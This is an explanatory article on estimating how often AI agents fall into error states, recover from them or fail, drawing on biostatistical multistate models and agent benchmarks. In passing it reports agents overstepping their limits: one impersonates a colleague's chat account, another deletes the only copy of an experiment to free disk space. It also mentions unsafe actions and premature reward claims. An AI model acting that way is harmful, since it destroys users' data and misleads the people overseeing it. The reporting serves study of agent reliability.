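# Estimating error and recovery transition rates from AI agent logs

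## What an agent log records and what a transition rate is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. At each turn, the model writes reasoning and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The environment returns a result, which goes into the model's next prompt. Each cycle is called a step. The software around the model, called the scaffold, builds the prompts, runs the tools and usually limits how many steps a run may take (the step budget). A run's trajectory, also called a log or trace, is the ordered record of its steps.

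Agents make mistakes during a task and often repair them. An agent that seldom makes mistakes but never recovers from them can have the same success rate as one that makes mistakes constantly but repairs them. On longer tasks, their success rates may well differ. A final score doesn't distinguish these two patterns, but a log can, at least in principle, because it shows when a run went wrong and when it recovered. Estimating a rate from the log is a statistical problem, and biostatisticians have worked on nearly the same problem since about 1950, with patients in place of runs.

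### One run, step by step

Here is an invented log. The task is to report the average order value for 2025 from a folder of sales files.

| Step | Action | Result | Step right? | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | One file for 2024, one for 2025 | yes | clean |
| 2 | Load the 2024 file | 1,840 orders | no | in error |
| 3 | Add up the order values | A total | yes | in error |
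| 4 | Divide by the number of orders | 41.70 | yes | in error |
| 5 | Print the first rows as a check | Dates from January 2024 | yes | in error |
| 6 | Load the 2025 file and redo the sums | 46.20 | yes | clean |
| 7 | Submit 46.20 | Task complete | yes | clean |

Step 2 is the only wrong step, but the error state, meaning the condition in which an uncorrected mistake affects the run, lasts from step 2 through the end of step 5. Steps 3 and 4 do correct arithmetic on the wrong table. At step 5 the model reads the dates and identifies the mistake, but the working figure is still 41.70, so the run counts as recovered only at step 6. An analyst who dated the recovery to step 5 instead would get a slightly higher recovery rate from the same log.

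A failure, by contrast, means that the run ends, or becomes certain to end, without the task being done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction using older terms from dependable computing: a fault is the candidate cause, an error is the deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. These labels don't always apply together. For example, a mistyped command that returns an error message and changes nothing is a wrong step, but it hardly puts the run in an error state.

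Wang and colleagues describe a real log with a worse ending. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. Someone who judged those 81 turns one at a time might mark many of them as acceptable, since waiting for an answer is reasonable. It is also hard to say at which turn the run went from being in error to having failed, because a message to the right person would have rescued it until quite late.

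### Three states and three probabilities

Suppose that after every step a run is in exactly one of three states: clean, in error, or failed. The error rate q is the probability that a clean run is in error one step later. The recovery rate r is the probability that a run in error is clean one step later, and the fatality rate b is the probability that it has by then failed irreversibly. Wang and colleagues arrange these in a matrix. The rows of this matrix, K, give the state before the step and the columns the state after it:

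| K | Clean after | In error after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean before | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| In error before | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed before | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to one because the run must be in one of the states after each step. The last row means that a failed run stays failed. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities over two steps, and its Nth power gives those over N steps. For example, if q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, then after two steps a run that starts clean is clean with probability 0.9484, in error with probability 0.0501 and failed with probability 0.0015.

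Wang and colleagues use the matrix to show how much recovery can matter. With q fixed at 0.03 and b at 0.05, the probability that a run survives 100 steps (has not failed by then) is about 0.1 with no recovery and about 0.6 with r = 0.25. The probability of being clean at step 100 rises from about 0.05 to about 0.6. They chose the values of q, b and r rather than estimating them from any agent, and the figure's caption labels the results "Computed illustrations, not empirical results".

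The size of the jump is easy to check by hand. At each step, a run in error leaves that state with probability r + b, and a fraction b/(r + b) of those exits are fatal. If r is zero, every error eventually ends the run, after 20 steps on average. If r is 0.25, only one error in six is fatal. Fatal errors then arise at a rate of roughly 0.03/6 = 0.005 per step, and the probability that none arises in 100 steps is about 0.61.

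A more familiar calculation leaves out repair. If each of N steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, all of them are right with probability p^N, which drops below one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99. In the matrix, this is the probability of never leaving the clean state. It underestimates the chance of success for any agent that can fix its mistakes.

The zero in the top right corner of the matrix means that a clean run cannot fail in a single step; it must spend at least one step in error first. This assumption suits the sales files. It suits less well an agent that deletes the only copy of a database, or one that discloses something it was not authorized to disclose, which Wang and colleagues count as a safety failure whatever the final answer. To allow for such cases, an analyst may want to add a fourth probability, from clean straight to failed.

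There is also no state for a finished task. A run that submits a correct answer can no longer fail, so success is a competing risk, meaning an ending that prevents other endings from occurring. Omitting this state has little effect on counts of moves between states, as long as the analyst stops counting when the run stops, but it matters a good deal when estimating what share of runs will have failed by step 100, since many will have finished long before then.

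### Counting moves in five runs

This example uses five toy runs, each with a budget of 10 steps. Every run starts clean, and the letters give the state after each step: C for clean, E for in error, and F for failed. Run 1 is the log of the sales files.

| Run | State after each step | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C E E E E C C | right answer |
| 2 | C C C C C C C | right answer |
| 3 | C C C E E F | wrong answer submitted |
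| 4 | C E C C C | right answer |
| 5 | C C C C C C E E E E | cut off by the budget |

To estimate the probability of moving from state i to state j, count the moves from i to j and divide by all the moves out of i. A step that leaves the state as it was counts as a move from i to i. The five runs contain 35 steps:

| Before the step | Clean after | In error after | Failed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
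| Clean | 21 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| In error | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |

So q is 4/25 = 0.16, r is 2/10 = 0.20 and b is 1/10 = 0.10.

There is a reason for dividing in just this way. Gasbarra, Kubjas and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete-time, discrete-state multistate Markov models from the perspective of algebraic statistics*, write the probability of a whole path as the probability of its first state times the probability of each move after it. For run 3 that product is (1 − q)³ × q × (1 − r − b) × b, or about 0.0066 at the estimated values. Multiplying the products for all five runs gives

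$$(1-q)^{21}\,q^{4}\,r^{2}\,(1-r-b)^{7}\,b.$$

The count ratios maximize this expression, so they are the maximum-likelihood estimates of q, r and b. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the same counting to agent traces, but adds a small constant to every count so that unobserved transitions do not get probability zero.

Ten steps in error are too few to estimate a recovery rate precisely. With two recoveries in ten steps, the usual exact 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the steps as independent when several of them come from the same run. For this reason, Wang and colleagues advise analysts to treat each task as a cluster when they calculate the uncertainty.

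The choice of runs matters as much as their number. An analyst who kept only the failed run, run 3, would get a recovery rate of zero and a fatality rate of one half. Collections of failed runs are common because people want to know what went wrong. For example, the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues annotated are all failures. Such a collection can be excellent for studying how errors start but useless for estimating r.

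### What the counting takes for granted

Run 5 was still in error when its budget ran out. Its recovery time is right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before any recovery, so the time is known only to be more than three steps. Leaving the run out would raise the estimate of r from 0.20 to 2/7, about 0.29, because it would discard three steps on which recovery could have happened and did not. Scoring the cut-off as a failure at step 10 would double b to 0.20. The count estimate keeps the run and counts only the moves in the log.

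This works only if the stop itself gives no information about what would have happened next, a condition statisticians call independent censoring. Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, point out that no test on the data can establish this condition, so analysts have to judge it from what they know about how the observations ended. A step budget fixed in advance should meet the condition. A scaffold that halts any run that repeats the same action five times would not, because it selects runs that are stuck and would probably have stayed stuck.

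The hazard of an event is the probability that it happens at this step, given that it has not happened before. Schmeller and colleagues give the general formula as the number of events at a given time divided by the number of subjects still at risk just before it. In the toy data, the hazard of a first error is 2/5 at step 2, when all five runs are still free of error and two of them make one. It is 1/3 at step 4, 1/2 at step 7, and zero at the other steps up to then. Multiplying the complements, 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, gives a probability of 0.2 of getting past step 7 without any error. The single rate q replaces these separate hazards with one number by assuming that the hazard is the same at every step, which is called time-homogeneity. With real data, it is worth checking the separate hazards before making this assumption.

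Much of the medical literature works in continuous time and uses transition intensities instead of transition probabilities. Jackson (2023), in *Multi-state modelling with R*, defines a transition intensity as the probability of moving from one state to another within a short interval, divided by the length of the interval, as that length shrinks to zero. An intensity is a rate per unit of time, so it can be larger than one. If an agent in error recovers with an intensity of 0.2 per minute and has no other way out of the error, the probability that it recovers within a minute is 1 − e^(−0.2), about 0.18, and the probability that it recovers within ten minutes is 0.86. That literature often writes an intensity as q, but here q is always the per-step error probability. For agent logs, it is usually better to measure time in steps, since a slow tool can make one step last ten minutes without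 giving the model another chance to err.

All of these estimates rely on the Markov assumption that, given the present state, the next state does not depend on how or when the run got there. Runs 1 and 2 are both clean before step 7, so the Markov model assigns them the same chance of an error at that step, although run 1 has an earlier mistake in its context and run 2 has none. It also assigns an error that is three steps old the same chance of repair as a new one. Neither assumption is obviously true of language models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge from the outset that a trajectory may not be Markov.

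Gasbarra and colleagues also relax the Markov assumption by letting the next state depend on the last k states, not just the last one. *Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model* (2021) describes a model whose clock restarts when a patient falls ill, so that the risk of death depends on the time since the illness began. Schmeller and colleagues describe a simple check of the assumption, which is to include the number of earlier events in a regression for the next one. If that number has a clear effect, the present state alone is not enough to predict the next event.

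### Patients who fall ill, recover and die

The states clean, in error and failed correspond to healthy, ill and dead in the illness–death model, a standard tool in biostatistics. In the model's basic form, healthy people can die without first falling ill, and ill people cannot recover. The reversible form allows recovery. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (2025) recommends the reversible form for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease whose symptoms come and go.

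The idea goes back to work on breast cancer. According to Yang (2008) in *Comment*, the statistician Jerzy Neyman became interested in how to evaluate treatments during a 1949 meeting in New York. Two years later, Evelyn Fix and Neyman published a model in which a patient moves between recovery and relapse until she dies or her doctors lose track of her. They estimated the rate of each move and used the rates to calculate the probability of surviving a given time, which could then be compared between two treatments. Fix and Neyman already worried that the rates might not be constant. An agent run follows a similar pattern when the agent errs, recovers, errs again and reaches its budget limit.

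Statisticians also had to deal with repeated events in medical data. In the heart failure trial that Schmeller and colleagues analyze, the 1,022 patients went back into hospital a total of 3,016 times, and 663 of them died. The conventional analysis uses only each patient's first event. Agent researchers do something similar when they look for the one decisive mistake in a run, but that mistake alone doesn't give a recovery rate.

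The transitions we observe also depend on when someone checks the state. *Multi-State Models for Panel Data* (Jackson, 2011) analyzes data from 614 heart transplant patients who had an angiogram about once a year to check for narrowing of the arteries. Forty-four times, a patient whose last check was clear had severe disease at the next one, and in Jackson's model such a patient must have passed through the mild stage between checks. An agent log records every step, but someone still has to judge the state of the run, and a judge who checks only every second step can miss changes in the same way. With the toy estimates, a run that is clean at one check is clean at the next with probability 0.74. That probability includes 0.03 from errors made and repaired in between.

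The reason for a check can matter too. Jackson explains that a doctor can schedule the next visit based on the patient's current condition without biasing the estimates, but that visits patients make because they feel ill will bias them. Cook and Lawless (2024), in *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data*, find the same problem in how patients join a study. Developers who read logs only after a user complains have both problems.

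Finally, doctors sometimes get the diagnosis wrong. The transplant data contain 63 apparent improvements, 46 of them from mild disease to none. A model that treats these as real gives a recovery intensity of 0.23 per year from the mild state. But the disease is thought to be irreversible, so Jackson fits a second model that rules out recovery and attributes the apparent improvements to angiogram errors. He estimates that an angiogram shows no disease in a patient with mild or moderate disease with probability 0.175. The correction is harder for agents because they do recover, so r can't be set to zero. Some unknown part of any recovery rate estimated from a log may come from errors by the person or model that labelled it.

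Real logs differ from the five toy runs in nine ways, each illustrated here by a dataset or an experiment. In TRAVERSE, a collection of 2,518 trajectories, annotators marked mistakes in individual steps, and an analyst must still decide how to turn those marks into states. TraceToChain, the software that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents, clusters similar steps instead of using hand labels, but the resulting states may have nothing to do with right and wrong. Language models used as judges mislabel steps, which is the same problem as with the angiograms, and the standard solution is a hidden Markov model. Coding agents' mistakes often surface long after they are made, so the time of the first error is uncertain. Runs in ReInBench stop before some recoveries can happen. With the run data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the question is how much one can learn about q,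 r and b from success and failure alone. Experiments that inject errors into a run test the Markov assumption. Studying premature claims of reward requires regression, because the rates have to be compared across models and conditions. Finally, a set of 23,392 episodes shows what happens when someone uses rates from short tasks to predict long ones.

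## TRAVERSE: counting transitions between right and wrong steps

The five toy runs came with a state after every step, but real logs have at best a verdict on each step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected such verdicts for 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. These consisted of 1,851 runs on tasks in a Linux terminal (labelled "computer use" in the paper), 565 on repairs to real software projects and 102 on analyses of biological data. They used 1,423 of the runs to build TRAVERSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find an agent's first mistake. Even the best of six frontier models found it in fewer than a third of the software and terminal runs. The agents in those runs used five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so their error rates may not hold for current agents.

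### When a step counts as wrong

Rahman and colleagues call a step wrong if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to something that changes the state of the task, so reading a file never counts. The decision must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time. It must also lead away from any path that could still solve the task. A later step can offset the mistake, so a run that contains a wrong step can still succeed.

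Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. A third annotator settled disputes, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved.

For later steps in the software and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues instead checked and standardized labels from existing datasets, including one from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In failed runs, the *CodeTracer* annotators started from the failing test and traced the failure back to the earliest decision that caused it. Solved runs had no failing test, so the annotators marked redundant steps and steps that the agent later reversed. They labeled a step incorrect when they were unsure about it. The number of wrong steps in a run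 therefore depends partly on how the run ended.

Before labelling their runs, Li and colleagues also dropped 1,425 that timed out. Many of these were probably stuck in an error, so dropping them makes recovery look more common. They dropped another 1,958 runs that were solved in fewer than ten steps. These probably contained few errors, so dropping them makes errors look more common.

The science runs have a label for the first mistake but not for every step, so the transition rates below cover only software engineering and computer use.

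### The two-state chain

After a right step, the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures are 40.4% and 58.1%. These four numbers are enough to fill in a two-state matrix for each domain:

| Domain | Step before | Next step right | Next step wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | right | 0.970 | 0.030 |
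| Software engineering | wrong | 0.596 | 0.404 |
| Computer use | right | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| Computer use | wrong | 0.419 | 0.581 |

The return rate, the probability that a right step follows a wrong one, is 0.596 in software engineering and 0.419 in computer use. If a run of wrong steps has the same chance of ending at every step, its mean length is one divided by the return rate, or about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. About 1% of these runs in software engineering, and 7% in computer use, would last more than five steps.

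The long-run share of wrong steps comes from a balance. In a long run, moves from right to wrong must be about as frequent as moves back. If w is the share of wrong steps, then (1 − w) × 0.030 = w × 0.596 in software engineering, which gives

$$w=\frac{0.030}{0.030+0.596}\approx 0.048.$$

The same calculation for computer use gives 0.053/0.472, or about 11.2%. In the labelled data, 737 of 17,117 software steps (4.3%) and 6,257 of 57,622 terminal steps (10.9%) are wrong. The match is close, as it would be for almost any set of logs, because the numbers of moves into and out of the wrong state within one run can differ by at most one. It confirms that the published figures are consistent with each other, but it doesn't test the Markov assumption.

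The number of runs with no wrong steps is a better test. Terminal runs average 31 steps. Under the matrix, a run of that length that starts with a right step has about a 20% chance of containing no wrong steps. In the data, 1,022 of 1,851 terminal runs (55%) contain none. Runs vary in length, and short ones are more likely to have no wrong steps, but this probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The gap is smaller in software engineering, with 41% predicted and 54% observed.

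Wrong steps bunch together in some of the runs, perhaps because some tasks are harder or because one error makes the next more likely. Either could explain the jump from 5.3% to 58.1%, and only experiments that plant errors in a run can distinguish between them.

### Why most runs with a mistake still fail

With a return rate of 0.419, more than 99% of spells of wrong steps in terminal runs should end within ten steps. There is usually time for that, since failed terminal runs in the benchmark last about 35 steps on average and the first mistake comes at around step 12. Yet only 30.5% of all runs with a mistake solve the task. The figure is 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use.

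Rahman and colleagues also report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs end on a step labelled right (a figure caption in the same paper gives 83.5%). Some of these runs contain no wrong step, so they must end on a right one. Without them, the share would still be at least 70%.

These results are compatible because a step can be right while the run is still in an error state. The label applies to the decision made at that step, and the error state depends on the situation after that decision. In the sales-file run, the steps are right again from step 3, but the run doesn't recover until step 6.

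Some direct evidence suggests that old mistakes persist through stretches of right steps. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort 6,967 wrong steps into fresh mistakes and consequences of earlier ones. Fresh mistakes fell from 58% of wrong steps in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A second model's labels agreed only moderately with the first's (kappa 0.64), but they showed a similar decline.

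The collection doesn't label when a mistake is repaired, but we can estimate a rough repair rate. About 19 of every 100 terminal runs with a first mistake solve the task. If each of these made one repair, and the other 81 stayed in error to the end, for about 22 steps each, there were 19 repairs in at least 1,782 steps spent in error. That gives a recovery rate r of about 0.01 per step, roughly one-fortieth of the return rate of 0.419.

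The estimate is crude. Some failed runs must have repaired their first mistake and then made another, and counting those repairs would raise r. Including the time that solved runs spent in error would lower it. Neither correction seems likely to close a fortyfold gap. An analyst who used 0.419 as the recovery rate in the three-state matrix would conclude that errors last two or three steps, when they may last most of the run.

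Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the domains to feedback. Agents doing software engineering often get a failing test or an error trace that exposes the mistake, and then a passing test that confirms the fix. Terminal tasks offer less of this feedback. Noticing the mistake doesn't seem to help by itself. Terminal agents that noticed it solved the task 18% of the time, compared with 16% for those that did not, and in software engineering both figures were 76%. Pooling the domains produces a misleading difference between agents that noticed and those that did not, because agents notice their mistakes more often in computer use, where few runs recover anyway. The overall figure of 30.5% has a similar weakness, since it depends on how many runs of each kind the collection contains.

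### Three definitions of recovery

Recovery can mean that the next step is right, that the agent has repaired the state, or that the run solves the task. TRAVERSE provides the first and last of these. The clearest rule for repair of the state comes from robotics. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra, a language model that controls robots directly. After a missed grasp, it counts a recovery once the object visibly rises with the gripper. Lifting an empty gripper doesn't count, even if the robot makes that movement as intended. Reaching the same goal another way also counts as a recovery, as when the robot failed to grasp a ball inside a cup and picked up the cup instead.

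By this rule, the agent recovered from 57.7% of 12,163 failed actions. Most of the failures come from one benchmark, RoboDojo, where the agent recovered from 57% of failed actions but completed 17% of the episodes that contained a failure. A long task can require many recoveries, and the agent fails the task if it misses even one.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, found a similar gap in phone apps. They mapped the screens of ten apps and marked which ones lie on a valid route to each goal. An agent deviates when it leaves the route and recovers when it returns to it. Agents returned after 56% to 86% of deviations, depending on the model and the instructions. But of the 1,301 runs that returned from every deviation, only 408 succeeded.

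| Data | Next step right | State repaired | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 60% of wrong steps | no label | 72% of runs with a mistake |
| Computer use (terminal) | 42% of wrong steps | roughly 1% per step in error | 19% of runs with a mistake |
| Robots (RoboDojo) | not reported | 57% of failed actions | 17% of episodes with a failed action |
| Phone apps | not reported | 56–86% of deviations (back on a valid route) | 31% of runs that returned every time |

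Returning to the route seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues matched runs by task, instructions, time of the deviation and earlier progress. Of the runs that returned within three decisions, 26% succeeded, compared with 13% of those that did not. Returning may not have caused the success, since some errors are easier to undo than others. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest rate of return, possibly because an agent that seldom leaves the route does so mainly on hard tasks.

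An agent can also solve its task and leave damage that nobody repairs. In one run in Rahman's collection that passed its check, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in all, and the step labels mark 54% of them as right.

Even with a fixed definition, the recovery rate depends on what the analyst counts. Du and colleagues get 57.7% when every failed action has equal weight, 60.7% when every episode does, and 76.2% when they count only the first failure in each episode. Runs that get stuck contribute many failures to the first figure but only one to the last. The time allowed also matters, because agents recovered from only 38.9% of the failures within ten actions. *GTAGym* (2026), a test of agents in video games, counts a recovery only if, within ten decisions,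 the agent completes the task or makes two consecutive moves that show renewed progress. Its agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors, or 31.7%. *When to Intervene?* (2026) introduces ReInBench, where agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors. These rates come from different agents, tasks and rules, so ranking them would mean little.

To estimate r in the three-state matrix, an analyst needs to know when the agent repaired the state. The return rate is useful for describing streaks of bad decisions, and the share of tasks solved for judging the agent overall, but neither can replace r. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) starts robots in a known error and separately records whether they correct it and whether they then finish the task without another error.

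The fatality rate b is even harder to estimate. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which studies coding agents, calls an error unrecoverable when the agent did not recover from it, but notes that this doesn't prove recovery was impossible. Likewise, a failed run in TRAVERSE doesn't show at which step recovery became impossible.

### Failures without a first mistake

The recovery figure of 30.5% covers only runs in which annotators could identify a first mistake. Many failed runs have none:

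| Outcome | First mistake marked | No first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 343 | about 800 |
| Failed | about 780 | 588 |

The two exact counts come from Rahman and colleagues, and the other two are approximations calculated from their percentages. The 588 runs are about 43% of all failures, and the share is 50% in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. Rahman and colleagues call these failures diffuse, meaning the trouble builds up over several weak decisions, none of which is clearly the wrong one.

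The three-state matrix cannot represent such runs because, according to the labels, they go straight from clean to failed. In the two-state count, they add long stretches of right steps, which lowers the estimated error rate. An analyst could add a direct transition from clean to failed, or ask annotators to mark an interval over which the run went wrong instead of a single step. Leaving the runs out is reasonable for studying what happens after an identifiable mistake, but not for predicting how often agents fail.

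### Intervals from whole runs

The steps of one run share a task, a model and often the same unrepaired mistake. Ten wrong steps from one stuck run therefore provide much less evidence about the return rate than ten from separate runs. Rahman and colleagues calculate margins of error for their percentages with the Wilson interval, a standard formula that treats observations as independent. For the return rate, the formula gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points, based on 6,257 wrong terminal steps. But those steps come from only 829 runs, so the true margin is probably wider.

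Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 runs have ten wrong steps each. In about half of the runs the agent returns to a right step with probability 0.8, and in the others with probability 0.2. The overall return rate is about 0.5. A formula that assumes 1,000 independent steps gives this rate a margin of error of ±0.03. Allowing for the differences between runs widens the margin to ±0.06.

The bootstrap handles this by resampling whole runs. From a set of N runs, the analyst draws N at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every step of each run drawn. The analyst counts the transitions again, recalculates the rate, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these rates. Runs without errors must stay in the set because they provide most of the evidence about how often errors begin.

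The five toy runs have only 3,125 equally likely resamples, so we can work through them all. About 8% contain no recovery. The bootstrap interval for r is 0 to 0.57, whereas the exact formula for independent steps gave 0.03 to 0.56. Five runs are far too few for a trustworthy bootstrap interval, but the method is the same with five hundred.

Resampling whole runs is common in work on agents. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) does it 1,000 times and *trajectory-judge* (2026) does it 10,000 times. *trajectory-judge* switches to an exact formula when an observed proportion is 0 or 1, because resampling would then return the same value every time and the interval would have no width. When runs are short, it may matter little whether one resamples whole runs or single checkpoints within them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a margin of ±0.032 from resampling runs and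 ±0.027 from resampling checkpoints.

Runs of the same task can be related. Each task in Zhang's phone study has 22 runs, from eleven models with two versions of the instructions, so the team resamples whole tasks. In Li's study, one annotator labelled all the runs of a task, up to 15 of them. Intervals for the TRAVERSE rates should therefore also come from resampling whole tasks.

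## TraceToChain: fitting a chain to states found by clustering

The rates from TRAVERSE depend on people having read thousands of runs. TraceToChain, which Tran-Truong and Le presented in April 2026, needs labels only for how each run ended, not for individual steps. It groups similar steps, treats each group as a state, and estimates how often runs move between states or end in success or failure. The method takes little labeling work, but its states describe what the agent is doing, which can be the same whether or not the run has gone wrong.

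### From steps to a chain

TraceToChain turns each step into a list of numbers, called features, that record the kind of activity, such as a tool call, a plan or a retry. It then groups the steps using Ward linkage, a standard clustering method. Ward linkage starts with every step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the steps and their clusters' centers.

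TraceToChain uses the silhouette score to choose when to stop merging clusters. For a given step, let x be its average distance to the other steps in its cluster and y its average distance to the steps in the nearest other cluster. The step's score is (y − x)/max(x, y), which is close to 1 when the step is much closer to its own cluster than to the other, and negative when it is closer to the other. TraceToChain tries a range of cluster counts and keeps the one with the highest average score. This favors compact, well-separated clusters, but the score doesn't measure whether a cluster predicts the next step or whether its steps are correct.

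With m clusters, the chain has m + 2 states, because success and failure each get an end state that a run never leaves. The three-state matrix had no state for a finished task, so this is an improvement. (A run that hits its step budget reaches neither end state, a problem that the ReInBench data show in detail.) If the matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between clusters and the column v holds each cluster's probability of ending in success at the next step, the probability of success within d steps is

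$$S(d)=e^{\top}\left(I+Q+Q^{2}+\dots+Q^{d-1}\right)v,$$

where I is the identity matrix and e picks out the starting cluster. Each power of Q gives the probability that the run is still going, and in which cluster, after that many steps.

### Smoothing and rare failures

The small constant that TraceToChain adds to every count is known as Laplace smoothing. If the logs contain c_ij moves from state i to state j, and c_i moves out of state i in total, the estimate is

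$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+\alpha}{c_i+\alpha(m+2)}.$$

The constant α is usually 1. The denominator includes it m + 2 times, once for each possible destination, so that the row still adds up to 1.

Suppose there are six clusters, and the logs contain 100 visits to one of them, none followed immediately by failure. With α = 1, the estimated probability of failure is 1/108 per visit, which implies a failure probability of 1 − (107/108)^100, or about 60%, over 100 visits. With α = 0.1, the same logs would imply about 9%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of α.

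The data don't determine the failure probability precisely either, and reporting only the smoothed estimate hides this uncertainty. With α = 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.034 per visit, which means a 2% to 97% chance of failure over 100 visits.

The bias shrinks as a state gets more visits. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of smoothing and bounds the share of a row's probability that it can shift. In the example the bound is 8/108, about 7%. That is small relative to the probability of a common move but large relative to that of a rare one, and failure at any particular step is usually rare.

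Smoothing has a milder effect in Tran-Truong and Le's illustrative chain for ReAct, a common agent design. The "wait" cluster has a 0.057 probability of ending in success and the same probability of ending in failure. With six clusters and α = 1, these figures correspond to one success and one failure in 27 visits. Without smoothing, each estimate would be 0.037, so smoothing raised both by about half.

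### Two tests and two intervals

TraceToChain tests whether one state of memory is enough by comparing the fitted chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. The second-order chain always fits the logs at least as well because it has more parameters. The Akaike information criterion charges for them:

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,$$

where k is the number of free parameters and L is the maximized likelihood. Lower is better. With six clusters, the first-order chain has 6 × 7 = 42 free transition probabilities and the second-order chain has 36 × 7 = 252. The second-order chain therefore wins only if it raises ln L by more than 210. In a small set of logs, real memory may fall short of that, so passing the test is weak evidence that memory is absent.

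The other test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks how well the fitted chain predicts the number of steps in successful runs. It measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if the p-value exceeds 0.05 and the first-order model has the better Akaike score.

TraceToChain needs both tests because the timing test can miss longer memory. Tran-Truong and Le simulated 15 sets of runs from a process with two steps of memory, and the timing test accepted the first-order chain for all 15, while the Akaike comparison rejected it each time. The combined rule accepted all 30 sets simulated from a true first-order chain.

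TraceToChain estimates uncertainty with two kinds of interval. The first comes from a Dirichlet distribution over each row's probabilities, with the row's counts plus α as its parameters. The second comes from bootstrapping whole runs. Their median widths are similar, at roughly 0.11 and 0.10, which is unsurprising for simulated runs, where successive moves are independent once the state is known. For real logs, the Dirichlet interval would probably be too narrow, because it doesn't account for any similarity between steps of the same run beyond what the state explains.

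The usual bootstrap keeps the clusters fixed and assigns each resampled step to the nearest center. Clustering again in every resample gives wider intervals because the states then vary too.

### What the held-out runs tested

The main validation uses simulated runs instead of logs from real agents. Tran-Truong and Le built a chain for each of seven frameworks named after real agent designs, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, and simulated 400 runs from each chain. They loosely modeled the chains on MAST, a collection of annotated failures in multi-agent systems. For each framework, they fitted TraceToChain to 200 runs and held out the other 200.

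The predicted and held-out curves of success by step d differed by at most 0.053 over the first 50 steps. The smallest p-value in the timing test was 0.78. These are good results. A difference of 0.053 is about what chance alone would produce, because a success rate near one half has a standard error of 0.035 in 200 runs.

The clustering was easy, however, because each simulated step came with features that marked its true state with a one and the other states with zeros, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. The noise would have to reach almost nine standard deviations to move a step halfway to another state. The validation therefore shows that the software recovers a chain when one exists and the features nearly identify the states. Tran-Truong and Le state clearly that they haven't established whether real steps fall into such states.

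The TraceToChain paper leaves raw runs from SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and tau-bench (customer service conversations) for later work, because using them first requires defining step features that stay stable across those logs. The public MAST data also lack the necessary features. No test on any of these data seems to have appeared since, either in a later version of the paper or from independent researchers. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites TraceToChain as a model of single runs but does not test it, and describes combining it with a model of repeated attempts as an open problem.

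### How merging states creates memory

Even if the agent's detailed behavior is Markov, clustering can destroy that property. For example, a hypothetical coding agent might always plan, search the code, edit, run the tests and submit, in that order, so each step determines the next.

Suppose the clustering puts searches and tests together as "tool call". The log becomes plan, tool call, edit, tool call, submit. Half of the tool calls lead to an edit and half to submission, so the fitted chain gives each transition a probability of 0.5. In runs simulated from this chain, half submit without editing anything and a quarter edit at least twice. The average number of edits is still one, as in the real log, but only a quarter of the simulated runs make exactly one edit.

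The missing information is in the step before the tool call. A call leads to an edit if it follows a plan, and to submission if it follows an edit. Merging states is safe if every state in a cluster has the same probability of moving to each of the other clusters and of staying in its own. Searches and tests don't meet this condition, so once they are merged, the next step depends on more than the current cluster.

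With enough logs, the Akaike comparison would detect this. So would the Chapman–Kolmogorov check, which compares the two-step moves in the log with the square of the one-step matrix. In the example, the squared matrix gives a probability of one half for being at "edit" two steps after "plan", but in the log the run is always at "edit" at that point. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check and a test of model order to states inferred from the reasoning of language models. First-order chains do well in most of that study's runs, but this supports only the states in that study.

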